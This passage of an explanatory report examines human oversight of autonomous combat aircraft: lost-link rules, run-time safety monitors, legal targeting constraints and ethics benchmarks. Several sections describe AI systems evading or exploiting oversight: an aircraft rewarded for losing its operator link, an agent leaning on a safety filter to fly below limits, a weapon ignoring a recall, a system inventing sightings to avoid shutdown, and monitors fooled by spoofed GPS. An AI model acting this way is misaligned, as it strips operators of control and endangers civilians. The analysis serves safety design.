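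If the aircraft continues its attack after losing its link to the operator, it preserves the mission and prevents the enemy from stopping it just by cutting the link. But the aircraft is then acting on old information. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a parked radar truck at noon, the link fails at 12:02, and the aircraft comes within range at 12:10. In those eight minutes, the truck may have driven into a village, or the commander may have called a ceasefire. An approval should therefore expire after a set time, or as soon as the target moves.

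"Continue" can also mean that the aircraft keeps flying but can't fire. An aircraft that has lost its link could keep searching, jam enemy radars or act as a decoy. This gives up some attacks the pilot would have approved, but it removes most of the incentive to lose the link. In the earlier example, an aircraft that may fire after losing contact gains 30 points by losing the link, while one that needs a current approval to fire gains nothing.

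The choice also affects training, because a policy will learn to stay where the radio works if losing the link always ends the mission. This is mostly useful, but it may keep the aircraft out of a valley where the enemy has hidden a radar, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay out of the rain. Designers can reduce this bias by not counting a lost link as a failure when the mission required the aircraft to fly out of radio contact.

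### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that militaries should rely less on the veto. Diplomats and researchers have debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons for years. The paper defines it as direct oversight by an operator who understands what the system is doing and has the time and means to intervene. According to the paper, such oversight makes the system depend on a data link that an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that made autonomy attractive.

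The proposed alternative, "meaningful human command", borrows from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. Under this approach, a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. Responsibility rests with everyone who trained, certified or commanded the system, and depends less on one operator's ability to stop it.

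In one fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

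Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. For a bleeding soldier, it probably is, since waiting could be fatal and a slightly longer drive does little harm. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because nobody answered, and the approval came after the decision. If an armed aircraft followed the same rule, silence would count as permission, which is the condition Hamilton's drone scenario depended on. A commander can approve a detour afterwards or order the vehicle to turn around, but can't recall a missile that has already hit.

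The proposal is more convincing for decisions that people can reverse. A commander could let a CCA change its route, altitude or search pattern during a lost link, and even exceed a planned limit on fuel or delay when the mission requires it. The authority to fire could stay fixed, so that the software cannot extend it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that designers still have to work out how to express a commander's intent in a form that a machine can process. Misinterpreting that intent may only waste flying time if the error concerns the route, but an error about targets could kill the wrong people before the link is restored.

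## Enforcing safety limits in flight

An operator can veto an attack only with a working link and enough time to think. Many of the limits that keep an aircraft from crashing have to be enforced much faster than a person can make that decision. Constrained training limits how often a policy breaks a rule on average, but it can't rule out a violation on any one flight. Engineers therefore add run-time assurance, a separate monitor on the aircraft that overrides the main controller when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.

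### A monitor and a backup

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic arrangement. In a typical version, the aircraft's computer repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It can be a learned policy, planning software or a human pilot, and nobody needs to have proved it safe.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft.
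3. If the aircraft could still stay within its limits afterwards, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, a trusted backup controller takes over. The backup is usually much simpler, such as a routine that levels the wings and climbs.
5. A switching rule determines when the main controller gets the aircraft back.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, and don't have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the policy. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see run-time assurance as an addition to it.

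In step 3, the monitor has to keep the aircraft in the safe set, which contains only the states from which the aircraft can go on obeying the limits. This is a stricter test than whether the aircraft is within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 meters from its leader. At 31 meters it is obeying the rule, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, it will inevitably break the rule, so it is already outside the safe set.

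In a simplex architecture, the monitor switches full control of the aircraft from one controller to the other. A common switching rule leaves the main controller in charge as long as a prediction of the next few seconds shows no violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule can fail, because by the time a violation appears in the prediction, the aircraft's momentum may have made it unavoidable. Switching at the edge of the safe set fixes this, but it sometimes takes control from a main controller that would have turned in time. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose better switching moments, and in most of their simulations the main controller kept control for longer without a loss of safety.

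It is difficult to prove that a fast jet's backup will always work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that doesn't need this proof. At every step, the monitor checks a complete escape plan and stores the latest plan that passed. If the next plan fails the check, or the computer runs out of time, the aircraft flies the stored one. In a test with 15 simulated F-16s crossing a circle, two collided under neural networks alone. With the monitor, all 15 stayed 1,500 feet apart and formed a pattern like a traffic roundabout.

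An escape plan has to end somewhere safe, and a winged aircraft can't pull over and stop as a car can. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could instead fly in non-intersecting circles until a human can step in.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter is a gentler kind of monitor. Instead of replacing the main controller, it makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe. The usual tool is a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed. Designers choose h so that it is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter has to keep

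h(x) ≥ 0

and it does so by accepting only commands for which

dh(x)/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at the limit and grows with distance from it. The aircraft may therefore approach the limit quickly when it is far away, but it must approach more slowly as it gets closer, and it may not cross the limit.

Shield AI set a floor of 10,000 feet for its agent in the ACE program, so h could be the altitude minus 10,000. Suppose α(h) is 0.2h, with time in seconds. The aircraft may then descend at up to 400 feet per second at 12,000 feet, 200 at 11,000 feet and 20 at 10,100 feet. If the agent commands a descent of 300 feet per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the aircraft reaches 11,500 feet, then gradually reduces the descent rate.

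This simple version ignores that an aircraft can't change its descent rate instantly. If the designer used 0.5h instead, the aircraft could descend through 11,000 feet at 500 feet per second, but it would then need to pull almost 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) to keep to the permitted rate. The designer has to choose a smaller α or define h so that it leaves room to pull out of the descent.

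When there are several limits, the filter searches for the command closest to the original that satisfies them all. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a proposed flight test of such a filter, called Have Leash. A learned policy would fly a crewed test aircraft, standing in for an uncrewed wingman, into formation with its leader, while the filter prevented collisions and kept the test aircraft inside the permitted area. The test aircraft's own safety system could switch off the experiment if the filter failed, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

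Filters produce smoother flight than sudden switching, but they intervene earlier and more often, so the main controller spends less time flying on its own near the limits.

### How early a monitor has to act

In the ACE dogfights, the X-62A and a human-piloted F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler doesn't specify whether this was the speed at which the gap was closing. If it was, the gap shrank by 1,760 feet per second. Had both jets flown straight at each other from there, they would have reached the 500-foot limit in

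(2,000 − 500) / 1,760 ≈ 0.85 seconds

A safety pilot who took one second to react would have been too late. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* notes that international standards expect airline pilots to respond to a collision warning within five seconds, and mentions a study in which nearly half responded weakly or incorrectly. These two jets would have closed 8,800 feet in five seconds, though a test pilot who is watching for trouble should react much faster.

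Once someone reacts, an aircraft on an exact collision course must still move about 500 feet sideways before the two jets meet. This takes about 1.9 seconds in a 9 g turn and 2.5 seconds in a 5 g turn, not counting the time needed to roll into the turn. The monitor would have to act when the jets are about 3,300 feet apart for the harder turn and 4,400 feet apart for the gentler one. If it waited until 2,000 feet, even the 9 g turn would move the jet less than 200 feet, which might prevent a collision but would break the limit. Each tenth of a second of delay in the sensors or computer adds 176 feet to the required distance.

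At this speed, a person can enforce a 500-foot limit only by judging several seconds ahead where the two aircraft are going. Shield AI's wider minimum separation of 1,000 feet added little time, because the jets would have covered the extra 500 feet in 0.28 seconds.

The same reasoning applies to a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. An aircraft flying straight at the fence at 600 miles per hour needs about 4,900 feet to turn parallel to it at 5 g, so the monitor has to act at least that far from the fence. The monitor enforces this limit however many points the target is worth, whereas a penalty for crossing closed airspace can be outweighed by a target worth enough points.

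### Auto GCAS

Run-time assurance already protects hundreds of fighters in which a human pilot is the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS to predict the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains that if a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

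In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The F-16 went into a dive and fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Much like the remote operator of a drone, the instructor could see the danger and transmit, but could not fly the aircraft.

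Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, citing the Air Force Safety Center, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them. In one of the disputed cases, the system gave a warning and the disoriented pilot pulled up manually. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

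The saves are good evidence that automatic recovery works with human pilots, who rarely need it, but an AI agent might rely on it constantly. Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. A perfect run of that length is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 560. That rate would be excellent for a pilot who needs the system once in a career, but an agent that triggered it ten times per flight could crash about once every 56 flights. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 1,670 recoveries are too few to show it.

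The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots have good reasons to fly low and might distrust a system that kept pulling them up during an attack. Pilots can also override it. On an uncrewed aircraft, designers have to decide who or what can override the system. If the mission software can do so whenever it calculates that a low pass is worth the risk, the safety limit is no longer a hard constraint.

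### Safety trips on the X-62A

The aircraft that carried the ACE agents has a broader version of this protection. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

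The Air Force had proved the trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when it installed the AI. This helps explain how engineers could reprogram the agents almost daily, since the protection didn't depend on what a new version had learned. Gray said all the AI test flights counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

A trip ends the agent's part in the test. This is acceptable over a test range because the safety pilot can fly the aircraft home, but in combat it would leave the aircraft flying steadily in front of an enemy.

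In April 2026, the Test Pilot School ran two more campaigns on the X-62A. HAVE HEAT was the series of T-38 intercepts with an infrared sensor. HAVE HOLIDAYS put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Adjustable limits would let a commander set a different geofence or minimum altitude for each mission, which the old trips weren't built to allow. Neither Kohler nor Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* gives results, such as how often the agent reached a limit or whether it ever exceeded one.

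### Replacing the safety pilot

In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, which has no cockpit. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes what the test team used in place of a safety pilot, and the gaps that a hazard analysis found before the flight. For the analysis, the team assumed that the AI could do anything at any time.

| Protection | What it did | Gap |
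|---|---|---|
| Command limiters | Kept each roll, pull and throttle command between a minimum and a maximum | Ignored unsafe combinations and earlier commands, so growing oscillations could get through |
| Automatic disable | Switched off the agent at speed or altitude limits | The team couldn't easily change the limits, or test the mechanism without flying up to the real ones |
| Remote pilot | Could switch off the agent at any time | Had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, or whether it was in control |

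Limiting each command isn't enough to keep the aircraft under control. An agent could roll hard left, then harder right, then harder left again, and lose control even though each command was within bounds. A monitor that predicts the aircraft's path would have a better chance of catching this.

The team also trained the agents to stay within the limits, had them switch themselves off if they exceeded one, and set rules for when people should abort a test. Bowers and Thomas judged the combined safeguards effective but imperfect. Test procedures could cover the remaining gaps, but they tended to be heavy-handed, and doing the analysis while the aircraft was being designed would have been better.

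When the Valkyrie's protections disabled an agent, automatic controls leveled the aircraft, steadied its speed and handed it to the safety pilot, who was now on the ground. In a war, an enemy may be jamming the link to that pilot. Level flight would then only postpone the problem, so a system on board has to be able to keep flying the aircraft.

The aircraft's flight autonomy is the natural candidate for the backup, and it could carry out the lost-link instructions that people loaded before takeoff. But it would then have to follow a route, avoid other aircraft and manage its fuel, perhaps for an hour. Engineers would have much more to verify than the roll and pull of Auto GCAS, and simplicity is one of the main reasons to trust a backup.

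### Where the guarantee ends

A proof of safety applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real aircraft differs too much from the model. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second and the monitor's model assumes a 5 g pull, which would stop the descent in about 350 feet. If battle damage limits the aircraft to 3 g, it needs about 700 feet. A monitor that waits until 400 feet above the ground will then intervene too late to prevent a crash, although 400 feet would be enough according to its model. Designers can allow for such uncertainty, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier, even on flights where nothing is wrong.

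The monitor also needs an accurate position for the aircraft. Auto GCAS depends on GPS and its terrain map. An enemy who can feed the aircraft a false GPS position could lead it across a geofence while the monitor still calculated that it was miles inside. A second way of measuring position, such as matching the ground below to a map, would make this harder.

Sometimes no command satisfies every safety limit. For example, a CCA in a valley might need to climb to stay above the ground limit when climbing would break the separation limit with the pilot's F-22 just above it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which limit the filter should relax. Because the CCA is uncrewed, they should probably protect the F-22, even if the CCA crashes as a result.

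Some newer monitors are themselves neural networks, which can handle systems too complicated for a hand-written barrier. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy and a safety filter separately and proves a result about the combination, assuming the filter is perfect. The paper says its learned filter is only an approximation, so the result isn't a guarantee for the controller that would fly.

A monitor can enforce only limits that it can calculate from measurements, such as altitude limits. It cannot determine whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, because that is a legal judgment that cannot be calculated from flight sensor data.

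### Learning to lean on the monitor

Engineers can switch on a monitor during training as well as in flight. The agent then explores without crashing, but it may never learn to avoid crashes by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with and without various monitors, then tested them with the monitor on and off. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, ran a similar experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

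| Task and training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, monitor | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, monitor and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, monitor | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, monitor and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Obstacles, filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Obstacles, filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Obstacles, neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The penalty applied whenever the monitor intervened. In the obstacle task, an agent trained with a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained without one. The first agent had nearly always succeeded in training, but partly because the filter did some of the steering.

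Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence only sometimes developed. It did not appear in the pendulum results for the same type of monitor, and in docking it varied with the random seed used for each training run. Across all their experiments, the most reliable approach was to train without a monitor and penalize violations. If the agent had to stay safe during training, a monitor with a penalty for each intervention worked best.

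The penalty seems to have helped more in Yang and colleagues' experiment, possibly because of its size. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 points for each step with an intervention, and a successful docking earned 1 point. Yang and colleagues multiplied their safety term by 100, while reaching the goal earned 1 point and progress toward it had a weight of 20. The experiments differed in many other ways, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

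Other researchers are less worried about dependence on the filter, provided it stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter needn't limit how well the agent eventually performs. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the agent learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. An agent that meets the filter only after training may keep proposing commands that the filter has to correct, which can make the system oscillate. In an experiment with a drifting car, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) found that the filter sped up learning and made fewer corrections as training went on.

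An agent can even use the monitor to perform better. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to balance or fly simulated machines with as few control updates as possible. Those trained with a monitor needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps, because they could wait longer between updates while the monitor guarded against failure. In one variant of the pendulum task, the controller relied heavily on the monitor, which intervened on 80.6 percent of steps.

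A combat aircraft could learn something similar. Suppose an agent scores better by flying low, and a filter enforces the 10,000-foot floor. The agent could command a steep dive at every step, and the filter would ease the aircraft down to the floor and hold it there. The flight would look well controlled, but if the altimeter read 50 feet too high, the aircraft would spend much of the mission below the limit.

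How much it matters that an agent relies on the monitor depends on how the monitor might fail. If the agent relies on it, a monitor failure alone can cause an accident, whereas an agent that flies safely without it would also have to fail. Engineers can test for this reliance in a simulator by switching off the monitor and counting the violations, as Hamilton and colleagues did. They can also record how often the monitor intervenes in flight, since a rising count would be a warning even if the aircraft never broke a limit.

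When a safety filter overrides the agent, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the software that estimates the value of actions on the command the aircraft actually carried out. Otherwise, if the filter replaces a dangerous dive with a gentle descent, the software may credit the dive with the descent's good result. After an operator's veto, engineers may want the policy to ignore the interruption when it learns, but it should learn to take the ground into account because the ground is always there.

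### When an override does harm

Enforcing one safety limit can expose an aircraft to another danger. A CCA hiding behind a ridge from a missile battery may fly so low that its ground-collision monitor pulls it up. The monitor works as designed and prevents a crash, but the climb also lifts the aircraft to where the battery's radar can detect it and a missile may destroy it.

In an example from Bowers and Thomas, software aborts a landing because it estimates that the crosswind is too strong, although the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel for another attempt. It has inferred the wind near the ground from the aircraft's sideways motion higher up. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and orders the aircraft to land, and the software aborts again. Each abort is cautious on its own, but together they use up the fuel. The software needs a rule for when running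 out of fuel is more dangerous than the wind, and the operator needs to know why it keeps aborting.

Designers can reduce the harm by making the monitor act later or less sharply. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to protect from high g, so if its structure allows a pull harder than 5 g, the monitor could wait longer before acting. A commander could also approve a lower minimum altitude for a wartime mission than for training. People should make these changes before takeoff or over an authenticated link during the flight, and the mission software should never make them.

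## Applying the law of war and rules of engagement

An aircraft can stay above its minimum altitude, inside its geofence and clear of other aircraft, and still attack the wrong people. The law of war depends on standards such as "excessive" and "feasible", which no instrument can measure. Commanders also issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against what their units may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law, and commanders can express more of them as numbers or lines on a map.

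### Four duties in an attack

Most of the written rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty the United States has not ratified. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in its online casebook that parallel rules exist in customary law, which binds countries whether or not they join a treaty.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. An air-defense radar nearly always qualifies. A bridge may qualify while an armored column needs it but not a week later. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use. Programmers can implement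 this by making the aircraft refuse to fire by default, but the protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so someone has to choose one.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule gives no formula for weighing lives and homes against military advantage. Software may be able to estimate how many people are near a radar, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plans, which may have changed since takeoff.

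The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. This last rule works like a strict ranking of objectives, with danger to civilians as the tie-breaker, so applying it requires a definition of "similar".

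According to a speaker at a roundtable published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the duty to take precautions continues up to the attack and sometimes during it. It falls on those with the authority and practical ability to take them. Designers therefore influence what a pilot can be expected to do, since a pilot with no live picture and no way to abort can take very few precautions.

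Finally, attackers must spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is defenseless because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress are also protected on the way down, though paratroopers aren't. A jet's sensors are unlikely to detect a white flag from several miles away. Missing the signal may not excuse the attacker, because the protocol also protects people whom an attacker should have recognized as out of the fight.

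The table suggests how an air force could divide these duties between software and people.

| Duty | Hard constraint in software | Judgment before takeoff | Person during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Refuse any target that is off the approved list or below a confidence threshold | The list and the threshold | Objects that are military only because of how the enemy is using them |
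| Proportionality | Refuse if estimated civilian harm exceeds a ceiling | The ceiling for each type of target | Any attack likely to harm civilians |
| Precautions | Require a second look and compare release points | Weapons, timing and warnings | Whether to cancel when the scene changes |
| Sparing people out of the fight | Never aim at a parachute or an individual person | Whether to allow attacks on equipment with a crew | Signs that a crew is surrendering or has abandoned its equipment |

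Some of these constraints are stricter than the law. For example, a ban on aiming at parachutes would also protect paratroopers, whom the law does not protect during their descent. An air force could probably accept this to have a rule that software can apply.

### Limits on target, area, time and number

The simplest technical proposal requires no legal reasoning in flight. Before takeoff, people decide what types of target the aircraft may attack, where, until when and how many times. The aircraft can check the last three limits with its navigation system, a clock and a count of its weapons. Only the limit on target type depends on recognition software, the part most likely to be wrong.

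The other limits reduce the harm from recognition errors. Suppose the software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a mobile radar. On a one-hour patrol over a desert site where 50 civilian vehicles pass, it will make an average of one error every 20 patrols. On a longer patrol over a city where 20,000 pass, it will make about 20 errors. A cap of two attacks would prevent the aircraft from acting on more than two of those errors before a person intervened.

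An attack within these limits can still be unlawful, for example if a market has opened in an area that was empty when the planners drew the boundary. The limits also let some valid targets escape, such as a radar truck that drives 100 yards outside the approved area. An air force can reduce both problems by drawing smaller areas, setting shorter times and renewing them often, but that requires a working link and a person with time to do it.

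### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, described a prototype that checks proposed attacks against legal rules during flight. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, much as a run-time monitor sits between a flight controller and the control surfaces.

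1. Recognition software labels the target and gives a level of certainty. If this is below a threshold set for the mission, the aircraft may not attack, but it can maneuver for a better look.
2. The governor converts sensor data, maps and orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions. A single match blocks the attack.
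4. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack. If it finds none, the aircraft doesn't fire.
5. It estimates the harm from different weapons and release points, and compares the result with a table of how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.
6. It either releases the weapon or blocks the attack and reports the reason, so that the operator or the planning software can change the plan.

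Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the system permanently, and two people must approve any change to them. Rules of engagement change with each mission.

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". The prototype's first demonstration supports this. A simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited attacks near cultural property.

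In the second, harder demonstration, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. The designers assumed that the bomb had a 90 percent chance of success against such a convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. For a Hellfire, they assumed a 20 percent chance and a radius of 20 feet. If each missile's chance were independent, all four together would have had about a 59 percent chance, with much less danger to the taxi. But the software started with the most effective weapon and would have tried a less harmful one only if the bomb's expected harm had been above the permitted level. Lawyers could disagree about whether sparing the taxi was worth a drop from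 90 to 59 percent, but here the order of the search decided the question.

The governor uses the table in step 5 to handle proportionality. The table has five levels of target importance and four levels of civilian harm. For example, a target at level 2 justifies low harm, and one at level 5 justifies high harm. The designers called these values purely hypothetical. Whoever set the real values would be judging proportionality in advance, for attacks they had not seen.

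It is unclear whether any military has adopted the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the law of war into software had mostly failed because of their complexity. It also found no practical way to imitate proportionality judgments.

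### When a civilian vehicle arrives late

In this invented example, the F-22 pilot from the earlier mission has approved a CCA's attack on the truck-mounted radar. Thirty seconds before release, a white van pulls up beside the truck. The CCA has a governor like Arkin's, which checks the attack again.

| Input | Estimate | Why it is uncertain | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck is a hostile radar | 97% | It may be a decoy, or the software may be overconfident | Accepts it, since the threshold is 95% |
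| The truck is in the approved area | Yes, by 400 feet | The enemy may be sending false GPS signals | Compares a second measure of position and refuses if the two disagree |
| No hospital or school is nearby | None on the map | The map is six months old | Accepts the map, and so misses a new clinic |
| The van is civilian | 70% | It may belong to the radar's crew | Treats it as civilian |
| People in the van | 1 to 8, average 3 | The sensors can't see inside | Depends on the design |
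| The van will be there at impact | 50% | The driver may leave | Depends on the design |

Suppose the commander has set a ceiling of two expected civilian deaths and the missile would kill everyone in the van. If the software multiplies the averages, it gets 0.7 × 3 × 0.5, or 1.05 deaths, and allows the attack. If it treats the van as certainly civilian, it gets 1.5 and still allows the attack. If it also assumes that the van is full and will stay, it gets 8 and rejects the attack.

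The law presumes that people are civilians when their status is in doubt, but this presumption doesn't settle whether designers should use the average number of passengers or the worst case. A cautious rule would be to assume the worst case whenever another look could narrow the estimate, and to have a person decide if the doubt remained.

Here, the governor should block the attack, cancel the earlier approval and send the pilot a picture of the van with the reason for the block. The pilot may have information the aircraft lacks, such as that a relief team is due in the area, or that the radar is about to guide a missile at a crewed jet. The CCA can wait nearby for the pilot's decision, at the risk that the radar leaves or the battery shoots the CCA down, and it abandons the attack if the link fails.

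The governor also has to check an area much larger than the blast area. If the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a van driving at 30 miles per hour covers 880 feet in that time, so it could be far outside the danger area at release and beside the truck at impact. If the van appears after launch, the pilot can prevent the harm only if the missile accepts new commands and can reach empty ground. The military has to take the precaution of buying missiles that accept new commands years before the attack.

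### Failures that researchers have imagined

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes several hypothetical ways a weapon might pursue its goal unlawfully. The paper reports no experiments.

In one scenario, a weapon that keeps learning during a war comes to favor targets that support the enemy's forces. It starts attacking bridges and power plants, which causes a humanitarian crisis. A fixed list of permitted target types would prevent this if it left out bridges and power plants. Freezing the software before takeoff should also prevent it, since the weapon changes its priorities as it fights.

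Encoding the legal test might work less well than using the list. A bridge that carries enemy supplies can be a lawful target, so software that checks only whether an object contributes to military action will often find that it does. The protocol gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations, which planners can mark on a map. For an ordinary power plant in military use, the main protections are proportionality and precautions, which are much harder to encode.

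In a second scenario, the designers measure enemy activity by the sound of gunfire, and the weapon attacks construction sites and fireworks. A target list of "sources of gunfire" wouldn't help, because the software would classify the fireworks as gunfire. Requiring a camera to identify an actual weapon would probably prevent most of these attacks, and a cap on the number of attacks would limit the rest. The designers should also replace the objective.

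A third weapon has orders to "defend at all costs" and ignores a recall after the fighting dies down. A time limit would work here if a separate release circuit enforced it, but it would not make the weapon return. On an aircraft, that would require giving the flight autonomy the authority to take over from the mission software.

The limits on attacks would not stop a surveillance drone from tracking aid convoys as suspicious, because the drone never fires. The harm comes later, if a convoy appears on a pilot's screen as a suspected enemy. The limits would also do little about a system that invents enemy sightings to avoid being shut down for poor performance. Both a target list and a governor would accept its false labels, and only an independent check of the sensor data could expose them. Inventing sightings this way is more plausible for a planner built on a large language model than for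 a small flight-control network.

Colijn and Podar conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. Their scenarios give good reasons to avoid vague goals and software that learns during combat, but don't show that a weapon with a short target list, fixed software and a separate release circuit would fail in the same way.

### Measuring ethical performance

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons could meet ethical standards. It doesn't build weapons or write their software. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for benchmarks that would rate both the ethical difficulty of a situation and a system's readiness to handle it. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said the team doesn't know whether its goal is even possible.

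One contractor, CoVar (2026), says the GEARS software it built for ASIMOV lets users design scenarios and test how people or algorithms handle the dilemmas in them. Two papers involving other ASIMOV contractors describe this kind of work in more detail, though neither mentions ASIMOV.

In *REBAR* (2026), Diller, Barnes and colleagues, some of whom work for the contractor Kitware, tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations, with civilians at different densities and distances. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that it should not be used where civilians are likely to be present.

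The drone's rules probably explain this. The conditions the paper lists for engaging a target all concern how certain the label is: enough confidence, several viewpoints and the same answer in consecutive frames. None concerns who is nearby. The software could recognize bystanders, but apparently no rule required it to act on that information.

The benchmark's scores also need careful interpretation. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A system's score is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In the paper's example, a system that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 percent. Diller and colleagues report both figures for this reason. A buyer who set a minimum score and ignored the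 confidence would favor software that failed easy tests, possibly including the one about bystanders.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) is by Akay, Tolley and Abbass of the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor. They assume that acceptable measures already exist for proportionality and for force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking. They ask how software should weigh the two in simulations that run too fast for a person to judge each case.

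In their invented example, one group of situations scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the other scores 8 and 10. A higher proportionality score makes an attack more acceptable. The table gives the results of three ways to calculate the weights.

| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First group | Second group |
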